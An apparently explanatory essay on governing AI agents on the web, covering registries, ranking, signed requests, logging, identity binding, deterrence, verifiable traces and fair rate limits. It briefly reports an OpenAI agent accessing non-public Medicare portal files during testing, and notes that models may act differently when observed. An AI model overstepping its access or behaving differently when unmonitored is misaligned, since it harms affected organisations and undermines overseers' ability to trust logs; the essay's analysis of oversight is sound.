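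The official registry is different because the MCP project both runs it and writes the specification. When it opened in September 2025, its maintainers came from PulseMCP, GitHub and Anthropic, according to the project's launch announcement (2025). The MCP Registry's moderation policy describes it as "quite permissive". Maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers for being buggy or insecure, duplicating others or containing adult material.

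They also remove entries in a fairly transparent way. An entry normally stays readable after they mark it "deleted", so other directories can see the decision and choose whether to follow it. Publishers can appeal on the project's public GitHub page. This comes close to Buterin's standard of visible fairness, although the maintainers warn that they do little active moderation and may miss entries they should remove.

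Some of the rules still require judgement. The policy counts "hacking tools" as illegal content and bans malicious software whatever its purpose, but security staff use some of the same tools to test their own systems. A strict maintainer could create the problem Hugging Face had when safety filters blocked its investigation. The terms of service in MCP Registry (2025) go further and forbid any use in which a failure could lead to death or injury. Read literally, that might exclude a server that helps a hospital monitor patients. The terms also exclude anyone legally barred from using the registry, even if their server is harmless.

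The maintainers can be permissive because they expect other directories to be stricter. Anthropic, whose staff helped to build the registry, reserves the right to remove a server from its own directory "at any time for any reason". A company that recommends tools to its customers has good reason to be selective. Still, many people will look for tools only in the directory that comes with their agent. If Anthropic removes the shoe shop from its directory, the shop's entry in the official registry will do little to help those customers find it.

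### Who comes first in the results

A directory with thousands of entries also has to put them in some order. Agentverse, a platform from the company Fetch.ai, hosts agents and lists them in a registry called the Almanac. Dey and Viradecha examined the platform in early 2026, when the Almanac had more than 36,000 agents. Anyone could read it, look up an agent by its exact address or see which agents had registered recently. A separate search service matched agents by keyword or meaning and could filter them by the kinds of message they understood. It returned at most 10,000 results, so no single search could show the whole registry.

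Dey and Viradecha think keyword search is too crude. They want an "Agent DNS", named after the internet's domain name system, that finds agents by meaning and gives more weight to those there is reason to trust. This would help buyers avoid frauds but also make trust scores very valuable.

For example, suppose 400 agents sell running shoes and the man's agent contacts the first ten. If the search service ranks sellers by past sales or ratings, a new seller may never reach the first ten and so never earn a rating. A random order would give every agent a one in 40 chance of being in the first ten, but a seller who registered another 400 copies of its agent would take about half the places. Agentverse uses a blockchain and lets anyone register, which makes it harder to keep a seller out of the registry but doesn't settle how to rank the sellers in it.

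No order can have a neutral effect when 400 sellers compete for ten places. A search service could still treat sellers fairly evenly by allowing each business one entry, publishing the main factors in its ranking and reserving two of the ten places for newcomers. The buyer would take a slightly higher risk on those two, but that seems reasonable because it gives new sellers a chance to prove themselves.

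Businesses will care a great deal about their position. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* warns that a business is "effectively offline" if its customers' agents cannot see it. The warning is sensible, although Cloudflare has an interest in making the problem sound urgent because it is promoting a way to measure that visibility. An agent told to save time probably won't look at a second page of results, as a curious person might.

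### How a website can check a signature

Shops want to know which agents are visiting them, but a program can easily copy the text that Muse or any other agent uses to identify itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a more reliable method called Web Bot Auth.

The agent's developer creates two mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from data that includes the shop's domain name and the signature's expiry time. The software sends the signature and the public key's location with the request.

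The shop fetches the public key to check the signature. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that information. No one can make a signature with the public key alone. Because the signature covers the shop's domain name, a dishonest website that receives a signed request cannot reuse it to impersonate the agent at the shop. The expiry time limits how long a request can be reused at the same shop.

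A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody who holds the developer's private key, but not that the agent is honest or whom it is acting for. A thief can publish a public key on his own website and sign every request correctly.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth to recognise shopping agents registered with a payment network, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. The signature then identifies the agent and also links it to an organisation that has agreed to vouch for it.

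### One bad customer among a thousand

On November 5, 2026, Cloudflare published a long position paper by Bryan Becker, which made the 14 complaints about agents on websites' behalf. Rijo reports that Becker also proposed an "Intermediation Principle", under which a person's relationship with a website should survive when the person sends an agent. The site should be able to recognise the customer, serve him and hold him accountable as if he had come himself. It should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, since an agent can do things that no person could.

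Becker argues that blocking agents will not stay practical. A site that dislikes virtual private networks can ask visitors to switch theirs off, but it cannot ask them to switch off their agents once most of them use one. He expects that agents may soon generate more traffic than people, though he gives no date.

Cloudflare therefore offers sites a "Hashed User ID", a string of characters that a hash function computes from an account name and that is very hard to turn back into the name. If one of a shared agent's thousand users is a card thief, a shop can block that user's string and keep serving the rest. This is weaker than identity binding because the shop does not need to learn anybody's name. The scheme depends on the agent's operator, since only the operator knows which customer each string belongs to. If the operator lets the thief open a new account in a minute, he will return with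 a new string.

The ID lets a site act on an agent's conduct while treating every developer's agent alike. But the Intermediation Principle does not have neutral effects, because it starts from existing relationships between people and websites, many of which depend on advertising. Another of Cloudflare's new controls lets a site block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements. This helps protect the shop's income, but a man who sent an agent partly to avoid the advertisements is worse off.

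The paper mainly covers agents that run on an operator's computers. It treats those that run on a customer's device separately, although the Ninth Circuit's ruling in Perplexity's favour gave developers a reason to run more agents on customers' devices.

Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take its ideas on agent identity to the IETF. Rijo points out that Cloudflare did not name the members. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the coalition includes small agent developers or only large companies and the firms that guard websites. The IETF should provide some protection against a one-sided standard, because it works in public and anyone may comment on a draft, but companies that can pay engineers to attend for years have more influence than someone who comments once.

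### Who decides which keys to trust?

Cloudflare sells websites tools for blocking agents and also keeps a list of agents that those tools recognise. Each developer who joins the list makes the tools more useful, and each website that buys the tools gives developers another reason to join. Critics fear roughly the position that Cloudflare claimed in October 2025, when it described itself as "uniquely positioned to enable trust protocols" (Cloudflare, 2025).

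Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* approves of the signatures but objects to the way Cloudflare uses them. To become a "Verified Bot" or "Signed Agent", a developer has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic stops and restores them when it resumes. Agent Community considers this both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

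Cloudflare has long vetted bots. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that its verified bots programme checked bots that were open about who they were and what they did. This helps shops that have no time to investigate visitors themselves. The traffic requirement is harder to defend as equal treatment. Cloudflare may need a certain number of requests to judge how an agent behaves, but the student's shopping agent could behave perfectly for years without making that many.

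Cloudflare replies that a bot can identify itself to any website and that the website's owner decides whether to admit it. Because Web Bot Auth is an open standard, another security company can check a bot's signature, and so can an online shop with a competent programmer. If Cloudflare refuses to list an agent, the agent can still prove where it comes from.

Email shows that an open standard only goes part of the way in helping a newcomer. Under a standard named DKIM, a mail server signs its messages and its owner publishes the public key, so anyone can check the signature. Google still has to decide which messages reach Gmail users' inboxes, because spammers can sign theirs too. A small business's messages may end up in the spam folder even if they are signed correctly, because the business has no reputation as a sender.

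A website that receives a correctly signed request from an unknown developer must make the same decision. Amazon can pay people to keep its own list of trusted keys, but a small shoe shop will probably use whatever list its security company provides. The consultant Mark Neely (2026) argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that most customers likewise accept the recommended permission settings, so "the default effectively becomes the standard". At the checkout, a payment network may decide instead. Dina notes that Visa's connection with ChatGPT was meant to let agents buy from about 175 million merchants. If many of those merchants come to expect registered agents, a developer whom the card networks reject will gain little from being able to sign requests.

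The reply therefore answers the charge that Cloudflare controls who can prove their identity much better than the charge that it influences who gets in. Any company with a widely used list would have that influence, and there is no obvious public body to take over the job. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian report, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find that when agents meet on the open internet, the organisations that deploy them cannot put many safeguards in place. They count identity standards for agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

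Browser makers have had comparable power for decades, because each keeps a list of the organisations whose website certificates its browser accepts. In 2017, after finding that Symantec had issued certificates improperly, Google decided that Chrome would gradually stop trusting the company's certificates. That was a severe penalty, but Google explained its reasons, debated them in public and gave websites about a year to switch. Cloudflare could similarly publish its reasons for each refusal and removal, and let websites replace its list with someone else's.

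Websites could also make the list matter less by requiring less trust at first. A shop can let any agent with a valid signature search its stock, block the ones that misbehave, and ask for more evidence only when an agent wants to open an account or pay. Poppy already allows for this graduated access. The student's agent could then find the shoes on its first visit, and the student could approve the payment himself.

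## How does logging change what agents and their principals do?

A shop can risk trusting an unknown agent a little if it can find out later who was responsible for any damage, which requires somebody to have kept a record. A principal who knows about the record may behave better, but may also have good reasons to fear it.

### What goes into a log

Many current proposals go back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper suggests attaching identifiers to what agents do, monitoring agents in real time, and keeping activity logs of some of their inputs and outputs for later use. Real-time monitoring doesn't require a log. A messaging service, for instance, can delete an abusive message at once without storing anyone's conversations.

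*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging each action together with the instruction behind it, the agent's authority to take it, what the agent sent to a tool and got back, and any approval. For the shoe errand, the log would include the man's request, his $100 limit, the search for size 43, the shop's list of matching shoes, and his consent to the payment if he gave it. An entry with only "bought shoes, $95" would not show whether the agent had followed its instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would add the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and would let users inspect what their agents had done.

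No single provider normally sees all of this. If the model company, the compute host and the shop all recorded the same agent ID, an investigator, or anyone else who got hold of the records, could link them.

Whoever keeps a log might alter it. One protection is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so it also has to give the latest one to an outsider from time to time.

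How long logs need to be kept depends on how long harm takes to surface. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into four Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files there. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and testing activity after the Hugging Face incident. If it had deleted its records after 30 days, it would probably have found nothing.

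Keeping records did not help the Australian agency much, though, because OpenAI, whose agent had broken in, also decided when to tell the agency. OpenAI emailed the agency's public inbox on September 10, 84 days after the break-in. Bot Mutiny reports that the company wanted to finish investigating first and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

### From an agent to a responsible person

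An agent's victim usually needs a person or company to hold responsible. Identity binding can supply one without anybody publishing the name, as Chan and colleagues explain in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. For the shoe errand, it could work like this:

1. The man proves his identity to an intermediary, such as his bank.
2. When he starts the agent, the bank gives that instance a random ID and privately records that the ID belongs to him.
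3. At the checkout, the agent presents the ID. The shop learns that a real person is responsible and that the agent may spend up to $100, but not who the person is.
4. The shop stores the ID with the order, and the model company stores it with its own record of the errand.
5. If the agent paid with a stolen card, the shop gives the ID to the police, who ask the bank for the name.

Licence plates work similarly, because anyone can write down a number but only some people can look up the owner. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask the intermediary for a name, and on what grounds. Much of the scheme's value for privacy depends on those rules, since a bank that gave out a name whenever someone asked would protect nobody's privacy.

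The ID has to belong to one instance because two copies of the same program can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one user's chat session. The paper points out that existing identifiers are too coarse. A user account doesn't distinguish between a customer's agents, and an airline can't identify an agent by its access key for a hotel booking service. An ID could also record which instance created which others, so that an investigator could trace fifty agents back to the one that launched them.

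The shop needs to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Cryptography can help with all three, as it does with signed requests, but the shop still has to trust the issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the others, perhaps because dishonest sites had more to gain from certification. A careless issuer of agent IDs could attract dishonest customers for the same reason.

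### Which agent did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a family whose AI assistant offers to speed up their internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

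Arbel and colleagues distinguish the problem of "thin" identity, which is connecting an agent's actions to a human principal, from the problem of "thick" identity, which is picking out the agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals.

Logs can provide thin identity if they cover the whole chain of delegation. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case where agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses someone else's skill to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. A log that contains only B's request shows who acted last but not who started the job. *SARC* (2026) therefore proposes that every entry list the chain from the original principal to the tool. It warns that when a managing agent summarises its helpers' work as "the agent decided X", the summary does not show who acted on whose authority.

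*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that when several organisations' agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep their logs consistent. But two agents that meet on the open web, like the man's and the courier's, may have no coordinator.

Thick identity is harder. Reid and colleagues want IDs fine enough to distinguish otherwise identical agents, which would at least show which copy did what. But suppose the man's agent runs as ten copies and one uses a stolen card. If all ten are on the same errand, shutting down one achieves little because the other nine carry on. If they are doing unrelated jobs, shutting down all ten stops nine that did nothing wrong. A court would need to know which copies share a goal to choose a useful penalty, and an ID doesn't show that. Arbel and colleagues add that an agent may change models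 or instructions mid-task, and that two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

For most errands the court can avoid this problem by penalising the principal. Whether that works depends partly on the chance of catching him.

### When misconduct stops paying

Suppose a principal can gain 100 by having an agent misbehave, and will pay a penalty of 1,000 if somebody traces the act to him. If he cares only about money, he will stop once the chance of being traced is above 10%, because the expected penalty then exceeds his gain. At a 5% chance, the expected penalty is 50 and he still gains 50 on average, while at 20% it is 200 and he loses 100 on average. More logging therefore doesn't always deter more misconduct. Logging that raises the chance from 1% to 5% reduces everyone's privacy without changing this principal's decision.

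Suppose victims notice 60% of acts of misconduct, a log still exists in 70% of those cases, and half of those logs lead to someone who can pay. The chance of tracing the person responsible is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. If providers start deleting logs sooner, so that only 15% survive until somebody asks for them, the chance falls to 4.5% and misconduct becomes profitable again.

The threshold also depends on what the principal has to lose. A principal who has only 400 cannot pay 1,000, so misconduct is profitable until the chance of tracing him reaches 25%. A company that would lose 10,000 in business if traced should stop at 1%.

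Penalizing the wrong principal also weakens deterrence. Suppose thieves use stolen IDs, so an honest principal has a 5% chance of paying a penalty of 1,000 for something he did not do. He then loses 50 on average even if he behaves honestly. If misbehaving raises his chance of a penalty to 12%, his average loss rises by only 70, which is less than the 100 he gains.

This assumes that the person who pays the penalty also chose the act. A man who sends an agent to buy shoes overnight may wake up to find that it used a discount code reserved for the shop's staff. Fear of a penalty could still make him choose a better agent or give it fewer permissions, but the effect may be small. If his agent does something like this on one errand in 200, and the shop traces one case in five, a penalty of 1,000 averages out to 1 per errand. He won't stay awake to supervise the agent to avoid that. If developers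 paid the penalties instead, one whose agents ran a million such errands could save up to 1 million by fixing the fault, so penalties on developers would probably achieve more.

An agent loses nothing when its principal pays a penalty, and it takes the penalty into account only if its training or instructions give it a reason to. Arbel and colleagues compare a law that can punish only principals to one that could punish Walmart for a murder committed by an employee, but never the employee. They argue that agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, so they would also adjust to legal penalties if they knew about them and the penalties interfered with their goals.

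Logging could plausibly deter an agent that runs a business for years, but it is less likely to deter a shopping agent that finishes in minutes and owns nothing. Arbel and colleagues propose giving agents something to lose through an "A-corp", a company that agents run and identifiable humans own. The A-corp could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued, so its agents would risk losing resources they need if they broke the law. It would also link the agents' actions to its owners. But it would deter only agents whose goals were stable enough for them to protect those resources.

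Models can also behave differently when they think someone is observing them. A clean log is therefore good evidence of what an agent did while it was being recorded, but weaker evidence of what it would do when it isn't. A shop that has seen a year of clean logs should still cap what the agent can spend and take complaints about it seriously.

### Choosing not to log

Suppose a nurse uses an agent to sort documents showing that her hospital concealed deaths, and then to find a journalist. A full log would contain the documents, her searches and the journalist's name. Chan and colleagues warn that reducing anonymity could hinder whistleblowing, discourage people from expressing new ideas and endanger their safety. The nurse is safer if the host and the model company keep no logs, because there are then none for hackers to steal, new owners to read or a court to obtain.

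The same policy protects a thief who uses an agent to test stolen cards. The chance of tracing him falls towards zero, so he can expect to gain from almost any misconduct, however large the penalty. If he gains 100 and his victims lose 300, that loss falls on the cardholder, the bank or the shop, none of whom chose the host or its policy. A host without logs may treat all its customers equally, whatever they do, but it favours its customers over the people their agents deal with.

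Logging everything would harm many people besides thieves. As agents take over people's shopping, letters and banking, a log of an agent's actions becomes nearly a diary of its user's life. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through one company. Governments or the company could abuse this, and criminals could use a leaked log to choose whom to rob. A handful of compute providers also dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

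Hosts can avoid both extremes. By 2024 some cloud companies offered language-model customers little or no logging if they accepted real-time monitoring for abuse. Google kept these customers' logs for 72 hours. Real-time monitoring can catch an agent that uses a forbidden tool or leaks sensitive data. It is much less effective against harm that nobody recognises at the time, like the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI discovered only after about eight weeks. Companies also offered these terms mainly to business customers, so the hospital might get a promise of confidentiality that the nurse could not.

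Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting what each reader of a log can see. A researcher who wants to know how many agents trade shares needs only totals. Someone studying how a fault spreads among agents can use records without names. An investigator with a particular suspect could get identifiable records after showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. The amount of detail should depend on the risk, much as US regulators collect personal information about traders above a certain size.

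A host or model company could apply this by keeping records of payments, account changes and newly created agents for several months, while deleting what an agent read within a few days unless somebody complains. The company would miss some slow-moving harms, but it would soon delete the nurse's documents. This seems a better default than keeping everything or nothing. The nurse would still have to trust the company to delete them, and a dissident whose government controls the company should not rely on that.

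### Evidence that does not depend on the host's word

A host can also lie about what an agent did. Suppose an investment fund advertises that an AI agent makes all its trades. The host could overrule the agent, replace its model with a cheaper one or invent its answers, and investors would see only the trades. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for money. It proposes "verifiable execution traces", which let outsiders check an agent's outputs without trusting its host.

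The operator first publishes a document that lists the agent's model and tools and explains how to verify each one. When the agent consults its model, an outside notary helps set up the encrypted connection, so the host cannot complete it alone. The notary cannot read the messages, but it signs a code that commits the host to their exact contents. The host can later reveal selected parts for anyone to check against the signature, while keeping passwords and private instructions hidden.

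A successful check proves that the declared model service gave that answer to that request, and that the request followed the published format. Grigor and colleagues tested the method on a trading agent. Decisions took 5.8 seconds on average, which is fast enough for occasional trades. Notarised requests take longer as a conversation grows. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary request took about 1.8 seconds, the first notarised request took 2.5 seconds, and the 32nd took 6.6 seconds.

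The proof depends on the notary and the model company being honest. It also doesn't show that the operator has revealed everything. An operator could withhold an answer it disliked, publish one late or present an old one as new, and the proofs would still be valid. Investors would know that the agent had recommended a trade, but not whether it had also recommended the opposite. A genuine answer can also be unwise or unlawful, so the method protects people from a host that forges its agent's work but not from an agent that misbehaves on its own.

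Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, addresses the power of marketplaces and other closed platforms to decide which agents to admit. He wants outsiders to be able to check whether a platform follows its own published rules, without appointing a new authority to do the checking. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, has designed a test that anyone can rerun on published data. In the version intended for real use, the test succeeds only if all five of these conditions hold:

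- At least 31 days have passed since the thresholds were fixed, with no valid public veto.
- At least 101 organisations that rely on the rules have passed a filter for fake identities.
- Those organisations form at least four independent clusters, judged by who endorses whom.
- No organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33%.

Someone who invented a hundred organisations might reach the required number, but the organisations would probably share endorsers and so count as one cluster. Everyone who runs the test on the same data gets the same answer, so nobody has to trust a particular company to do the counting.

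This proves less than Kroehl hopes, because the five conditions describe the organisations that rely on the rules, and all five could hold while a marketplace wrongly turned away a student's agent. MolTrust's signed verdicts on individual requests come closer to showing whether a refusal was justified, because anyone can recheck whether a request was within the agent's written authority, such as a spending limit. But the marketplace can ignore the verdict, and rechecking it cannot reveal that somebody left out a record or entered a false one.

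Kroehl addresses the conflict between permanent records and privacy by putting only coded identifiers in the public record. Destroying the key makes it impossible to link them to anyone. Outsiders can still check that nobody has altered the record, but an investigator can no longer use it to find the person responsible.

The system is also at an early stage. MolTrust's registry has run since March 2026 but contains only dozens of agents. One organisation operates it. The five-part test works in a demonstration on a test network, but nobody yet knows how well its filter for fake identities would resist a determined attack.

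## Can a rate limit be fair to every agent?

Fake identities are also a problem for a much simpler rule, the rate limit. A service needs one because its machines can answer only so many requests. The cap can be the same for everybody, and the service needn't know who built an agent or what it is doing, which makes the rule look neutral. But the service has to decide whom to count, and anyone can easily copy an agent.

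### Sharing 1,000 requests a minute

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a minute. One person uses it through one agent, a firm uses it through 49, and both want as many answers as they can get. Their shares depend on the rule:

| Rule | Person | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 per agent | 20 | 980 |
| Cap of 500 per principal | 500 | 500 |
| First come, first served, if the firm sends 99 of every 100 requests | 10 | 990 |
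| Auction, if the firm bids more for every request | 0 | 1,000 |

A cap of 20 requests per agent treats the agents equally but gives the firm 49 times as much as the person. A cap of 500 per principal gives the firm and the person the same limit, but the service has to know that one firm runs 49 of the agents. This cap can also waste capacity. If the person needs only 20 requests, 480 go unused unless the service lends them to the firm, which then has 980 again. The person loses nothing by this, so the choice between the two caps matters only when he wants more than 20.

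Equal shares per principal aren't always fair either. The firm might be a travel agency, with each agent booking a trip for a different customer. Fifty people would then be waiting for answers, and it would be sensible to allow 20 requests for each person.

First come, first served requires no information about anyone, but it favours whoever sends the most requests or has the fastest connection. An auction favours whoever can pay the most, although it lets someone buy a few answers when they badly need them, for instance to rebook a cancelled flight.

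Compute hosts already use some of these rules. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* that common software for running language models answers requests first come, first served. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell priority service to customers who want faster answers, and some hosts offer discounts to customers who can wait.

Delays hurt agents more than they hurt someone who asks a chatbot one question, because an agent may make dozens of calls in a row, each depending on the last. *HiveMind* (2026) notes that a coding agent whose call fails midway usually cannot recover and loses the context it has built up. An overloaded host therefore probably does less harm by making new agents wait than by refusing calls from agents halfway through a task.

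Lee and colleagues define a fair share by task. Each agent that starts a task gets an equal share, which it divides among any helpers it creates. If one of the firm's agents had created the other 48, all 49 would share 500 requests, or about 10 each. Their scheduler, Duru, estimates how far each agent has fallen behind its fair share and gives priority to those that are behind. In tests on recorded workloads from real agents, Duru reduced a measure of slowdown among the worst-served agents by 44% on average, while handling 92% to 127% as much work as the best existing system.

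This removes the advantage of creating helpers. But the firm can still start 49 separate tasks and get its 980 requests back.

### Why counting agents fails

Changing the number would not make a per-agent cap fair. Suppose anyone can create agents for free and the service cannot tell which agents belong together. It then cannot distinguish the person with one agent and the firm with 49 from 50 people with one agent each. Fifty people should get 20 requests each, but the person should get 500 and each of the firm's agents about 10. No rule based only on the information available to the service will get both cases right.

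The firm also has a reason to add agents. If the service divides its capacity equally among all agents, a firm with *k* agents gets *k*/(*k* + 1) of the total when there is one other agent, which is 98% with 49 agents and 99% with 99. Lowering the cap to 5 requests per agent doesn't help, because the firm can still get its 980 requests with 196 agents, while the person gets 5.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence over a system. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with software and creating fake accounts to stream it.

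The classic analysis is by Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He considered networks in which strangers' computers store one another's files. A user who keeps copies on three computers is safe if one fails, but not if all three are the same computer under different names. Without a trusted authority, the user can check only by setting each supposed computer a task that one machine could not do three times over, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved four limits on such checks:

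- An attacker with 49 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 49 participants.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, one machine can pass any number of them, because it can finish one and start the next under a new name.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can collect vouchers for several names.

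John Douceur concluded that a large network without a central authority cannot prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. Prevention would require all participants to have nearly the same resources and all identity tests to happen at once. Equal resources are even less realistic with agents, since one principal may have a phone and another a data centre.

### What each remedy gives up

The cap per agent fails only if agents are free to create and nobody identifies their principals. Fees and deposits remove the first condition, and proof of personhood and identity checks remove the second.

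A fee per agent makes copying expensive, but the fee may have to be high to stop a race to add agents. Suppose each agent costs 5 cents a minute, and the person and the firm both value an answer at 1 cent. Each gains by adding agents until both have 50. One more agent would then bring in just under five extra answers, worth less than the agent costs. Each now gets 500 answers a minute, worth $5, but spends $2.50 on agents. With one agent each, they would have received the same 500 answers for 5 cents each. If the person cannot afford 50 agents, he gets less than half of the answers.

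A refundable deposit costs an honest principal little. At $100 per agent and 5% interest, a person with one agent gives up $5 a year and a firm with 49 gives up $245, which is unlikely to stop the firm from running that many. A deposit is more useful against misconduct, because the service can keep the money when an agent breaks a rule. But the service then has to judge what agents do, so it no longer treats them the same regardless of conduct.

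Proof of personhood, such as an eye scan, shows that a different human is behind each account without necessarily revealing who they are. It suits the person better than the firm, since it isn't obvious how many shares a firm should get. The firm could also pay 48 people to lend it their accounts.

An identity check removes anonymity, at least towards whoever does the checking. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. But in practice, somebody has to verify by hand or in person that each person has only one identity, and find and cancel stolen identities. For companies, the check must also cover ownership, because otherwise one firm could register 49 subsidiaries separately.

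### Limits without names

A website doesn't have to do the checking itself. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how an agent can prove that it is within a limit without revealing its user. With the simplest version, the errand for running shoes would go like this:

1. The man logs in to the platform that supplies his agent, which allows him, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. His software picks a random number for each token and disguises it. An issuer signs the disguised number.
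3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
4. The agent gives the shop one token with each request. The shop checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

The shop learns that the visitor is within his limit, but neither the shop nor the issuer can link the token to him. The scheme still depends on the platform to count honestly. A platform that gave out too many tokens could lose the issuer's trust.

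A limit for each user is much fairer than a limit for each platform. If a shop allowed every platform 500 requests a minute, 2,000 people using a popular agent would each get one request every four minutes, while a student with a home-made agent could use all 500 himself. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a standard for limiting each user anonymously. An April 2026 draft acknowledges that anonymity rules out block lists and audits of a bot's behaviour. A shop that relied on this standard alone could slow down a card thief but couldn't trace him through its logs.

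Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that rate limits work only if they depend on something scarce. Apple's system, in use since 2022, depends on owning an Apple device. Mozilla objects that this gives hardware makers control over what software people may use on the web. Mozilla would instead let many organisations vouch for users, based on a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing. A website could then raise or lower a visitor's allowance according to their behaviour, without seeing how much allowance is left or recognising them on their next visit. Agents could carry their users' credentials.

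Mozilla's design protects privacy by hiding which organisation vouched for a visitor, so the website has to give everyone the same starting allowance, one low enough for visitors vouched for by the least reliable organisation it accepts. The firm could also buy access. If a phone number costs $5 a month, 49 cost $245 a month. Mozilla's plan spreads the authority that Douceur thought necessary over many organisations, which makes abuse of that authority less likely but gives the firm more chances to find a careless organisation.

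### A faster entrance for agents

A service can also use rate limits to draw agents into a channel it can supervise. Chan and colleagues suggest combining strict limits on ordinary access with looser ones on an agent channel, which could be a separate software interface or a reserved block of internet addresses. The service could monitor this channel for unusual activity, close it in an emergency, and apply special rules there, such as a right to undo mistaken orders.

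Suppose a shop allows 5 requests a minute through its ordinary pages and 50 through its agent channel, where each agent has to present an ID. An errand of 60 requests takes 12 minutes through the pages and 72 seconds through the channel, so an honest principal whose agent has an ID has no reason to disguise it as a human. A thief who wants to test 4,000 stolen cards probably won't present an ID, so he stays with the ordinary pages, where testing them all would take one visitor more than 13 hours. The shop no longer has to recognise every agent, because most of them have a reason to identify themselves. It also has more reason to suspect automated visitors that still use the ordinary pages, which disadvantages a student whose agent has no ID.

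The incentive fails if a firm can easily pose as many humans. Suppose the channel limits the firm to 500 requests a minute in total. If its 49 agents pass as 49 shoppers, they get only 245, so the channel is better. If the firm can pass as 200 shoppers, it gets 1,000 and has no reason to use the channel. A shop that wants agents to identify themselves therefore also has to make human visitors hard to fake.

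Chan and colleagues warned that it might soon become harder to attract agents to such channels. At the time, agents struggled with pages designed for people, so a simpler interface would have been attractive by itself. By July 2026, according to Pattison and colleagues, agents could navigate the web quickly and get round many controls. The main advantage a channel can offer them now is probably speed.

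A shop could also abuse the arrangement by making ordinary access too slow to be useful and then charging agents to use the channel. This would resemble Yelp's paid licence, except that the shop wouldn't openly ban other agents.

### How much traffic, and at what price?

Personal agents are still a very small part of web traffic. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, examined 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were agents browsing for a person and 44% were other bots. Packer sells a service that detects agents, so he had no commercial reason to report a low number. His customers' websites may not be typical, but PPC Land reports that in Cloudflare's count for June 2026, the largest group of automated visitors was crawlers that collect training data, rather than agents.

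The security firm HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level, according to Fortune (2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that it was still a tiny percentage of the total. DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN, measured a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). At that pace, a share of 0.2% would reach 1.5% in about a year and a half.

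As Pattison and colleagues explain, a US court in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) ordered an auction-comparison company to stop crawling eBay's site because it treated the crawling as a trespass on eBay's property. The crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, but the ruling did not make that share a legal limit. In 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails that had not damaged or impaired its servers, so a website that sues for trespass has to show harm or a reasonable expectation of it. Thousands of customers' agents also differ from one company's crawler. Where load is the real problem, Pattison and colleagues' principle of using the least restrictive means favours a rate limit over a ban.

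The traffic also comes from very few companies. In October 2026, Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN recorded, and Muse alone sent 59% (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). About 85% of requests went to product and search pages. A shop can therefore agree on limits for most of its agent traffic with just two companies, and has little commercial reason to design a good limit for anyone else.

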